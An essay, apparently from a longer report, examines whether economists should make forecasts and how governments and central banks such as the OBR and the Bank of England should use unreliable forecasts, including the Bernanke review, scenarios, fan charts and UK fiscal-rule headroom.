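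Donovan (2018) argues in *Economists should not make forecasts* that a precise number misleads, because economists know that their models give a range but headlines and social media posts leave it out. The official figures used to judge forecasts are also revised. American statisticians first reported that output had barely grown in the first quarter of 2015, then that it had shrunk at an annual rate of 0.7 percent. By 2018 they put growth at 3.2 percent. A forecast of 3.2 percent would therefore have seemed badly wrong in 2015 but correct in 2018.

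Failed forecasts may also lead people to distrust economists' advice on subjects that economists do understand. In *Stop predicting recessions!* (TheMoneyIllusion, 2016), Sumner calls recession predictions "corrosive" because they teach the public to expect foresight and reward pessimists who get lucky. An article from the IEA, a free-market think tank in London, argues that economists "oversell" themselves. According to the article, the Bank of England expected growth of 2.3 percent in 2017 before the Brexit vote. After the vote, the Bank cut this forecast to 0.8 percent, then raised it to 1.4 percent in November and 2 percent in February. These changes gave people who followed them some reason to doubt the Bank's next statement.

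Neither writer measures how much trust economists have lost. One of the most damaging cases in Britain, the Treasury's prediction of a recession after a vote to leave the EU, was an estimate of what a decision would do, which is the kind of work critics of forecasting want economists to keep doing.

### Can economists advise without forecasting?

In the same essay where he compared economists to dentists, Keynes predicted that living standards in progressive countries would be four to eight times as high within a hundred years, which means growth of 1.4 to 2.1 percent a year. Living standards in rich countries had risen at least fourfold well before 2030. He also imagined a fifteen-hour working week, but full-time workers still work more than twice that.

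Dentists also make predictions, such as that a small cavity will grow if it isn't filled. But a dentist has an easier job than an economist, because she and her patient want the same thing. Tony Greenham, of the Royal Society of Arts, objects in Harford's account that economic policy involves clashing schools of thought, and that voters should choose between them. The Kent Clark Center's *On Economics and Dentistry* gives an example from the Center's poll of European economists on Germany's constitutional limit on borrowing. Of the panel, 47 percent agreed that such limits impose discipline on public finances, and 53 percent agreed that Germany's limit substantially constrains vital investment. Economists can describe that trade-off, but they have no special authority to decide how to resolve it.

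The engineering comparison has a similar gap. A reader commenting on one of Sumner's Econlib articles replied that engineers look for cracks only because they know that cracks come before a collapse. Engineers need to know how bridges fail, but they don't need to predict when. Sumner's remedy, however, does require a forecast. He wants the Federal Reserve to keep total spending in the economy on a steady path and to act as soon as markets expect it to drop (Econlib, 2016). The central bank would still be acting on a prediction, though it would come from traders, who may forecast better than economists.

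A central bank can't avoid forecasting, even if it never publishes a number, because interest rates take a year or more to have most of their effect on inflation. Suppose the delay is 18 months, the target is 2 percent, and inflation is 4 percent only because energy prices jumped last month. The jump will drop out of the annual figure within a year. A committee that raises rates because inflation is 4 percent is in effect forecasting that it will still be 4 percent in 18 months, and its rate rise will push inflation below target after the energy effect has gone. A committee that leaves rates alone is forecasting that the effect will fade.

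But the delay doesn't justify an elaborate method. The Bank of England's inflation forecasts for two years ahead have been no more accurate than those from an equation that uses only past inflation. Cochrane praises Milton Friedman for getting cause and effect right without a quarterly inflation forecast. Friedman wanted the money supply to grow at a constant rate whatever the outlook. Such a rule removes the need for regular forecasts, but its author still has to predict that the economy will behave well under it. In the 1980s the link between money and spending shifted, and central banks gave up their money targets.

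Cochrane's distinction also faces an objection quoted in himaginary (2017), a Japanese economics blog. If random noise makes the economy impossible to forecast, the same noise affects the data that economists use to choose between models of policy. Suppose a stimulus adds half a percentage point to a year's growth, while growth varies for unrelated reasons with a standard deviation of 2 points. An economist comparing years with and without a stimulus would need about 128 of each for the effect to reach a t-statistic of 2.

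A comparison group removes much of this noise. If the gap between two similar regions varies by only half a point a year, four independent comparisons are enough to detect an effect of the same size. So the objection is serious for advice on interest rates or a national stimulus, which affect everyone at once, but much weaker for advice on a minimum wage that only one region raises.

Cochrane and the IEA both make the safer claim that economists at least know the direction of an effect. Both use the minimum wage as an example, and the IEA says a minimum wage will probably increase unemployment by an amount nobody can know. But research on the size of the effect, which mostly finds small job losses or none, is a better guide for a minister than the supposed direction alone.

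### What a budget needs

A finance minister needs to know how much the government will borrow, as well as how much each measure will change that amount. A correct estimate that a tax rise will bring in £2 billion does not show whether the government will borrow £80 billion or £150 billion, and officials need a borrowing forecast to plan how much debt to sell. The estimated effect of each measure also depends on a forecast of borrowing, since the OBR adds the cost of each measure to a baseline.

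In *My Telegraph Article after the Autumn Statement*, John Redwood, a former Conservative minister, proposes giving up some forecasting. He thinks nobody can forecast borrowing five years ahead, so chancellors should judge a budget by its first year. He is right that the fifth year is very uncertain, and he admits that first-year forecasts have also been poor. But a government judged only on the first year could hide the cost of any measure by starting it in the second. If Congress voted today to keep the $40,000 limit on the state and local tax deduction after 2029, a first-year test would show no cost.

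In *Why Forecast?* (2017), Jagjit Chadha, who then ran Britain's National Institute of Economic and Social Research, defends forecasts that are usually wrong. He imagines a game in which a player rolls two dice and receives the total in pounds. The best forecast is £7. It will be wrong five times in six, but the player should still use it to decide how much to pay for a turn. A forecast of "7, plus or minus 2" will be right two times in three.

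If a new charge takes £3 from every roll, the forecast drops to £4, and the chance of ending with nothing or a loss rises from zero to 1 in 12. Chadha thinks people should read the forecasts about leaving the EU in the same way. They implied lower growth on average and a higher risk of recession, so a good outcome would not have refuted them. This argument defends his own institute, which had forecast that a vote to leave would make growth in 2017 almost 1 percentage point lower, but not the Treasury, which had presented a recession as the expected result.

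A forecaster can also answer Donovan by publishing a range of outcomes, as one could for the dice. Diebold (2015), in *Cochrane on point vs density forecasting*, quotes Cochrane himself saying that all forecasts should have "error bars". Diebold warns that such ranges are often too narrow.

Chadha also argues that economists learn from their errors only if they first wrote down what they expected. In its 2026 evaluation, the OBR found, like the Bank of England, that the second-round effects of the 2022 energy shock were much larger than forecast. It changed its assumption about these effects before assessing the 2026 energy shock. The new assumption may prove no better, but outsiders can check it only if the OBR publishes its forecasts.

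### When ministers make the forecasts

If economists stopped forecasting, other people would supply the numbers, because people "simply cannot live without predictions", according to Project Syndicate's *Forecasting Is Fallible, Yet Necessary*. In government, ministers would supply them. *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (Frankel, 2011) compared official forecasts in 33 countries with what happened. The table shows how over-optimistic the average forecast was.

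| Years ahead | Budget balance, percent of GDP | Economic growth, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

Overly optimistic growth forecasts explain much of the optimism in budget forecasts. Frankel found that the budget balance improved by about half a point for each point by which growth beat the forecast. Overestimating growth by 1.8 points would therefore account for about 0.9 points of the 1.5-point overestimate of the budget balance. In Britain and the United States, the three-year budget forecasts were too optimistic by about 3 percent of GDP. That was roughly the size of the average deficit, so both governments kept forecasting that their deficits would disappear.

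The optimism was greater in booms, especially in euro countries, whose rules limited deficits to 3 percent of GDP. *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts*, a later study that builds on Frankel's, found that most euro governments with deficits above the limit forecast every year until the crisis of 2010 that their deficits would fall below it. A minister can meet a rule about future deficits by changing the forecast, which is much easier than cutting spending.

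Part of Frankel's result may be due to bad luck. Many of the three-year forecasts cover 2001 to 2009, and the recession at the end of that period would have made an honest forecaster look optimistic too. Comparing forecasters over the same years gives better evidence of political pressure. The White House has overestimated growth more than CBO has. Frankel also cites a study that found the Japanese government's growth forecasts were 0.7 percentage points too high 16 months ahead and significantly less accurate than private ones.

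Chile avoided the bias. Under rules it adopted in 2000, panels of outside experts estimate the economy's trend output and the long-run price of copper, on which the budget depends. Its growth forecasts for the year ahead were on average 0.8 percentage points too low, and the government saved most of the money from the copper boom of 2003–08. But Chile is only one country, and South Africa, Canada and New Zealand also produced budget forecasts that were too pessimistic.

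Britain handed its official forecast to the OBR in 2010, and the evidence on whether accuracy improved is mixed. A minister answering for the Treasury told Parliament that the OBR's forecasts of GDP and borrowing have typically been more accurate than the Treasury's earlier ones. But *The OBR's forecast performance* (Atkins, 2023), the office's own review, reports that its average errors are larger than the Treasury's at every horizon because of the pandemic. Both can be true if the pandemic produced a few enormous errors. The two bodies also forecast different decades, so neither comparison is a fair test of skill.

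The change didn't end the optimism either. The OBR's 2025 evaluation, quoted by MNI, found that its forecasts were too pessimistic about growth one year ahead and too optimistic further out. Outside forecasters made the same mistakes, which suggests a shared misjudgement of the economy more than political pressure. Cuthbert, a critic of the OBR, suggests that the optimism also arises because a central official forecast will almost always assume that the government's policy succeeds.

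*The OBR*, an attack on the forecaster by the campaign group Conservative Way Forward, adds up the errors in the OBR's one-year GDP forecasts between 2010 and 2023 and gets £558 billion. Without the forecasts made in 2019 and 2020, the total is £138 billion, so the pandemic accounts for three-quarters of it. Even this group doesn't want to abolish forecasts. It wants the government to consult more forecasters, and it wants a team to challenge the OBR's assumptions.

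The evidence for independent forecasting is therefore stronger on forecasters' motives than on their accuracy. The OBR's *Forecast evaluation report October 2016* gives its purpose as reassuring people that the forecast does not reflect "politically motivated wishful thinking". It adds that having to justify a forecast in detail discourages forecasters from making judgements they couldn't defend.

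### Testing the line: a capital gains tax

The proposal to keep calculations and drop forecasts works only if economists can tell them apart. Estimating the revenue from a rise in capital gains tax, which investors pay on the profit from selling assets, looks like a calculation. Suppose a government raises the rate from 20 to 24 percent, and investors plan to sell shares next year that cost them £140 billion and are worth £200 billion at today's prices. The taxable gain is £60 billion, and 4 percent of that is £2.4 billion.

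But investors will sell at next year's prices. Annual share returns have a standard deviation of about 16 percent, so the table shows the result if prices move by that much. The last column assumes that investors respond to the higher rate by holding back a tenth of their gains.

| Share prices next year | Taxable gains before any response, £ billion | Extra revenue if nobody responds, £ billion | Extra revenue if investors hold back a tenth, £ billion |
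|---|---|---|---|
| 16 percent lower | 28 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| Unchanged | 60 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| 16 percent higher | 92 | 3.7 | 1.5 |

An ordinary year in the stock market can therefore make the estimate wrong by more than half. An official who assumes that prices will stay unchanged or grow in line with the economy is still forecasting share prices, and she has no better way to do it than the strategists who publish year-end targets.

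Part of the calculation doesn't depend on that forecast. If investors hold back a tenth of their gains, the higher rate increases revenue from the tax by 8 percent in every row. It raises more than the old rate as long as they hold back less than a sixth, whatever share prices do. An economist with good evidence on how investors respond can tell the minister this with some confidence, but she can't say how many pounds the tax will bring in.

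Every calculation about next year contains a prediction, and its reliability depends on what the economist has to predict. Economists can predict the number of pensioners and total wages fairly well, but not share prices or how patients will respond to a new drug benefit.

Forecasts vary just as much. The Bank of England's forecasts of inflation in the current quarter are much more reliable than CBO's 2022 estimate of the savings from the drug-price provisions, which later turned into a cost. An economist who gave up all forecasts but kept all calculations would therefore lose some of the profession's best numbers and keep some of its worst. The distinction between forecasts and calculations holds fairly well where the law fixes the amounts, or where a comparison group shows how people respond. It fails where the answer depends on the price of an asset, or on how people will react to something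 new.

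## How should governments use forecasts they know to be unreliable?

Central banks and finance ministries can't avoid forecasts, but they can choose how much their decisions depend on a single forecast. The Bank of England has reduced the role of its central forecast since 2024, while the UK Treasury still adjusts taxes and spending to meet a rule about the forecast budget balance three years ahead.

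### The Bernanke Review

In July 2023 the Bank of England's governing body asked Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman, to review the Bank's forecasting. Bernanke (2024), in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, compared the Bank with six other central banks. He found that its accuracy had worsened about as much as theirs, and thought unusually large errors were probably inevitable given the shocks of those years.

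Bernanke was harsher about the Bank's tools. Some key software was out of date, COMPASS had significant shortcomings, and makeshift fixes had made the system so unwieldy that staff struggled to produce alternative scenarios or learn from past errors. Staff also tended to make small changes to the previous forecast, and to adjust a model's output by judgement without repairing the model. Bernanke warned that these habits could hide lasting changes in the economy. The Bank's own tests are consistent with this concern for GDP and unemployment, where one forecast revision helps to predict the next.

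Several of Bernanke's 12 recommendations concerned what the Bank of England publishes. He wanted it to give less emphasis to the central forecast, partly because that forecast assumes Bank Rate will follow the path traders expect. Suppose traders expect a cut from 4 to 3 percent, but the Monetary Policy Committee means to stay at 4. The Bank would then publish a forecast of high inflation that Committee members don't expect to come true. Readers could infer that the Committee disagrees with traders, but not by how much. Publishing a second scenario with Bank Rate at 4 percent would show them. Bernanke deferred the bigger step of publishing the Committee's own forecast of Bank Rate, as several other central banks do.

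He also advised the Bank to drop the fan charts it had published since 1996, because he thought they had weak conceptual foundations and the public paid little attention to them. He suggested replacing them with a record of past errors and a discussion of the main risks, with scenarios where useful.

The Bank of England (2024) committed to all 12 recommendations of the Bernanke review on the day it was published. It agreed that fan charts had not been an effective way to tell the public about risks, but said it would have to consider whether scenarios could replace them.

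### What the Bank changed

In November 2025 the Bank of England began publishing a central projection with "risks and scenarios" around it, according to Pepperstone's *November 2025 BoE Review* (2025), a broker's commentary. In February 2026 the Bank described the projection as what most of the Monetary Policy Committee expected if two risks, persistent inflation and weak demand, did not materialise to a meaningful degree.

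After war broke out in the Middle East, the Bank went further and published an April report with no central forecast, only the three energy-price scenarios, which Reuters (2026) labelled A, B and C in order of severity. Committee members then used the scenarios to explain how they might vote. investingLive (2026) reported in May that Swati Dhingra thought interest rates were already high enough to avoid a rise in Scenario B. Sarah Breeden said the Committee would have to move quickly if a long conflict fed strongly into wages and prices. Traders learned how these two members would respond to events that nobody could predict.

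In November 2026 the Bank of England went back to a central projection and published two scenarios alongside it. It expected inflation to reach about 5 percent by the middle of 2027, well above the peak in two of its April scenarios and below the peak in the third. If the Bank had published only the middle scenario in April, it would have prepared people for much lower inflation.

The Bank of England has not adopted all of Bernanke's recommendations. It still uses COMPASS, with improvements, and still draws a fan around its projection. It now bases the width of the fan on past forecast errors, so the fan is close to the error record he wanted.

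### Can anyone check a scenario?

One clear advantage of fan charts over scenarios is that outsiders can test them. If a fan should contain 90 percent of outcomes, about 2 in 20 separate forecasts should miss it. Six or more misses in 20 would happen by luck only about 1 percent of the time. The econometrician Kenneth Wallis ran tests of this kind in 2004 and found that the Bank's fans for inflation had been too wide. In 2022 inflation went far outside the fan the Bank had drawn in August 2021. Scenarios can't be tested this way because the Bank gives no probabilities for them. Even if inflation reaches 5 percent in 2027, that won't show whether the April report was right or wrong.

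The test is slow, though. Twenty one-year forecasts that don't overlap take twenty years, and by then the economy may have changed.

Several former members of the Monetary Policy Committee favour relying less on one number. Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank, and John Kay argued in *Radical Uncertainty* (2020) that nobody can put meaningful odds on many of the events that matter most, as Knight and Keynes had thought. King has complained that the OBR gives the chancellor "just one precise number", according to City AM's *Former OBR chair takes aim at Rachel Reeves’ fiscal rules*. Jonathan Haskel and David Miles, also former members of the Committee, now run the OBR with Tom Josephs. In the OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), published in October, the three say the analysis of risks and scenarios is as important as the central forecast.

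But the OBR has kept its fan charts as well. The fan in its October report puts the chance that inflation will average more than 4.5 percent in 2027 at one in five. The OBR says this is based only on past errors, not on how uncertain things are now, so the fan is no wider during a war. The report's "severe shock" scenario works through a war's effects step by step.

| Effect of the severe shock | Change in borrowing in 2031–32, £ billion |
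|---|---|
| Higher energy prices alone | +4 |
| Higher interest rates | +15 |
| Higher wages and prices in response | −13 |
| Total | +6 |

The last effect lowers borrowing because the government has frozen income tax thresholds, so higher pay brings in more tax. Unlike a fan chart, this lets a minister see that the outcome depends heavily on wages, and that borrowing would be £19 billion higher if wages did not respond.

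The two methods can be combined. In 2025 Tobias Adrian, Domenico Giannone and two co-authors proposed weighting scenarios so that together they come as close as possible to a statistical forecast. Their method also shows which outcomes none of the scenarios covers.

Scenarios can miss important outcomes. In July 2020 the UK's Office for Budget Responsibility published three scenarios for recovery from the pandemic, which differed mainly in how quickly output recovered and how much permanent damage remained. Unemployment peaked at 10 percent or more in all of them, but the actual peak was a little over 5 percent, largely because the government extended its job-support scheme. None of the scenarios included the inflation that followed.

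The July 2020 figures for spending and revenue in 2024–25 were both far too low, partly because of that inflation, although the errors largely offset each other in the OBR's later comparison of borrowing. The scenarios helped readers think about the danger the OBR already had in mind, but three scenarios that vary the same thing give a false impression of covering the possibilities.

### A budget rule tied to one number

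Britain's main fiscal rule requires the current budget to be in surplus in 2029–30. The current budget is revenue minus day-to-day spending, so it leaves out investment. In its October 2026 forecast, the OBR expected the government to meet the rule with £15 billion to spare, a margin that politicians call headroom.

Revenue in that year should be about £1.5 trillion, so a shortfall of 1 percent would use up the whole £15 billion margin. So would cash GDP growth 0.3 percentage points a year below forecast. If interest rates on government debt were 1 percentage point higher throughout, that would use up £13 billion of the margin, and the ten-year rate had varied by that much since March. Half of the OBR's three-year-ahead forecasts since 2010 have missed by more than £34 billion. The OBR puts the chance of meeting the rule at 56 percent.

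The forecast itself also changes. Since the pandemic, the OBR has revised its forecast of borrowing in the third year by an average of £18 billion, up or down, before counting new policies. If revisions follow a bell curve and are as likely to go up as down, there is about a one in four chance that the next one alone will wipe out a £15 billion margin.

Chancellors have changed policy in response to such revisions. In October 2024 Rachel Reeves left a margin of £9.9 billion against her fiscal rule. The forecast then worsened, and in March 2025 she made cuts of £14 billion to meet the rule, as reported in City AM's *OBR chair*. Richard Hughes, then the OBR's chair, told MPs that such a small margin left policy vulnerable to "very small changes" in the forecast.

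In November 2025 she raised the margin to £22 billion. The OBR's figures show how it then fell to £15 billion.

| | £ billion |
|---|---|
| Margin in November 2025 | 22 |
| Better forecast by March 2026 | +8 |
| New policies by March 2026 | −6 |
| Worse forecast by October 2026 | −11 |
| Policies in the October 2026 Budget | +2 |
| Margin in October 2026 | 15 |

The forecast improved in March largely because of higher share prices and lower interest rates, which are among the hardest things to predict. New policies used up most of the gain, and interest rates then rose again. Ben Zaranko of the Institute for Fiscal Studies told a House of Lords committee that governments treat forecast changes as "money to spend", according to Care England's *The UKs fiscal framework* (2025).

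The rule also lets governments postpone difficult decisions. In October 2024 the OBR expected the current budget to reach surplus in 2027–28. By November 2025 the expected date had moved to 2028–29, and by October 2026 to 2029–30. The Lords committee similarly criticised the rule that debt must be falling by the third year of the forecast. WiredGov's *Fortifying the fiscal framework report published* (2026) quotes its conclusion that a government can meet this target with promises it never keeps.

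The economist and blogger Davies (2026), in *headroom on the headroom*, argues that such a rule makes policy follow random forecast errors. He thinks investment suffers most, because postponing a project is easier than dismissing staff. He adds that stopping and starting projects wastes money. This objection applies better to earlier rules, because cutting investment does little to improve the current budget. However, a second target, for the government's net financial liabilities, still gives ministers a reason to cut investment.

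Forecast revisions contain some information. When interest rates rise, for example, the government should expect to borrow more. But it shouldn't change taxes at once in response to a revision of £5 billion or £10 billion that the next one could easily reverse.

### What the Treasury Committee found

In December 2025 the House of Commons Treasury Committee opened an inquiry called "The OBR: 15 years on". Hughes had just resigned because outsiders had gained early access to an OBR report (Treasury Committee, *The Office for Budget Responsibility*, 2026), and the OBR was already facing criticism of its forecasts and its supposed power over ministers. Three economists told the inquiry that the fiscal rules were "close to meaningless" unless the government made them less sensitive to the forecasts (Angeloni, *Fiscal rules 'close to meaningless' unless sensitivity to OBR forecasts is reduced*).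 The Resolution Foundation defended the OBR, citing evidence that such independent bodies lower government borrowing costs.

In September 2026 the Treasury Committee rejected any fundamental change to the OBR's role or independence. In the committee's *Don't shoot the messenger* (2026), its chair, Meg Hillier, blamed the trouble on chancellors who choose "razor-thin margins". She is right that the OBR doesn't set the margin. But chancellors of both main parties have left small ones, so a rule that works only when they are cautious also has a weakness.

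The MPs also recommended an additional ten-year forecast that would have no bearing on the rules. Doug Elmendorf, the former CBO director, supported the idea because it would let governments show the later benefits of investment. In 2020, for example, the OBR expected most of the gain from higher public investment to come after its five-year forecast ended. The second five years would be even less reliable than the first, so it is sensible to keep them out of the rules.

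### Larger margins

The simplest remedy is to aim for a bigger surplus. The OBR estimates that a margin of £25 billion would give a 60 percent chance of meeting the rule, and £50 billion a 70 percent chance. Going from £15 billion to £50 billion would take tax rises or spending cuts worth about 1 percent of GDP and still leave a 30 percent chance of missing the rule.

These odds depend on the width of the OBR's fan chart. If forecast errors followed a bell curve with half of them larger than £34 billion, a £15 billion margin would give a 62 percent chance instead of 56 percent, which is still not much better than even.

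A larger margin can also absorb a worse forecast. When the forecast worsened in early 2025, Reeves had £9.9 billion to spare and made immediate cuts. When it worsened by £11 billion in 2026, the government had a larger margin, let it shrink and made a net adjustment of only £2 billion. Two episodes are weak evidence, and the OBR now formally assesses the rules only once a year, which also reduces the pressure to react.

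Governments have to rebuild the margin in good times, or it works only once. Stewart Wood, the Labour peer who chairs the Lords committee, urged Reeves not to treat the margin as a reserve for extra spending, according to City AM's *Labour peer tells Reeves not to use headroom as ‘piggy bank’*.

Similarly, a government with a tolerance band acts only when the forecast balance leaves a set range, such as a deficit of up to 0.5 percent of GDP. The Treasury included a limited version in the present rules, which it wrote in 2024. The danger is that ministers start to aim for the bottom of the range.

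### Rules that respond to data

Some policies adjust to the economy without a forecast. In a recession people pay less tax and more of them claim benefits, so the government supports their incomes. Economists call these taxes and benefits automatic stabilisers. If output falls by £30 billion and the government bears 40 pence of each lost pound, it borrows £12 billion more and private incomes fall by only £18 billion.

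A fiscal rule can interfere with the stabilisers. A limit on this year's recorded deficit would need no forecast, but it would force the government to raise taxes or cut spending by £12 billion in the middle of the recession. A rule that applies to the third year ahead avoids that, because the OBR will usually expect the economy to have recovered by then. Britain therefore accepts the risk of forecast errors so that the stabilisers can work.

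Governments can add new stabilisers. In 2019 the American economist Claudia Sahm proposed that the government send payments to households as soon as the indicator in the Sahm rule signalled a recession. The indicator did so in the first half of 2008, when the consensus forecast for the year still showed growth. Congress instead relied on 12 emergency unemployment laws, and had to guess each time how long people would need the money.

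Automatic rules make errors too. Sahm's indicator crossed its threshold in the summer of 2024, and no recession followed. The payments she proposed would have been worth about 0.7 percent of GDP, or roughly $200 billion, when inflation was still above the Federal Reserve's target.

A badly designed rule can also do lasting harm. Britain's state pension rises each year in line with prices or earnings, whichever rises faster. Suppose prices rise by 8 percent and earnings by 2 percent in one year, and the reverse happens in the next. Prices and earnings both end up about 10 percent higher, but the pension goes up by 8 percent twice, or nearly 17 percent in all. The government plans to end this effect from April 2030.

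### Policies that do tolerably well in several futures

Where no automatic rule exists, policymakers can compare how each option would turn out in several scenarios and choose one that avoids the worst results. Bernanke calls this approach risk management and compares it to buying insurance.

Suppose a central bank with a 2 percent inflation target considers three scenarios. If it leaves interest rates alone, inflation in two years will be 1.5 percent in the mild scenario, 2 percent in the middle and 5 percent in the severe. Each percentage point it adds to interest rates lowers inflation by half a point. The table shows how far inflation would be from the target, in percentage points.

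| | Mild | Middle | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave rates alone | 0.5 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Raise by 1 point | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Raise by 3 points | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

A committee that looked only at the middle scenario would leave rates alone. Suppose instead that it weighs all three scenarios, thinks the mild and middle ones equally likely, and judges results by the squared miss because large misses do the most harm. Raising rates by 1 point is then the best of the three choices if the chance of the severe scenario is between about 15 and 38 percent. Below that range, leaving rates alone is best, and above it, raising them by 3 points is best.

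So the committee does need a probability, but only a rough one. A member who puts the severe scenario at 20 percent and another who puts it at 35 percent can vote the same way. Not publishing the odds therefore harms accountability more than decisions, because outsiders can't tell whether the committee took the severe scenario seriously enough. The result also depends on which scenarios the staff include. A committee that had worked only with scenarios like the OBR's from 2020 would have had no reason to insure against inflation.

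### Publishing the errors

Bernanke also wanted the Bank to routinely explain its large errors and to review any part of a model that had contributed to them. The Bank's rerun of its August 2021 forecast with actual energy prices is an example. The law requires the OBR to review its own forecasts every year.

Publishing forecast errors makes it harder to blame every miss on unexpected events, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will correct the errors. The Bank's unemployment forecasts stayed too high in 2015–19, although its own evaluators had already found them biased.

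The OBR's October 2026 forecast will be a useful one to review. It has inflation peaking at about 3.75 percent in early 2027, well below the 5 percent that the Bank expected a few weeks later. Part of the gap arises because the OBR used market energy prices from mid-August, and these had risen by the time it published. The OBR also judged that wages would respond less than in 2022, because workers now have less bargaining power. When it reviews the forecast, it can put in the actual energy prices and see whether its judgement about wages was right.
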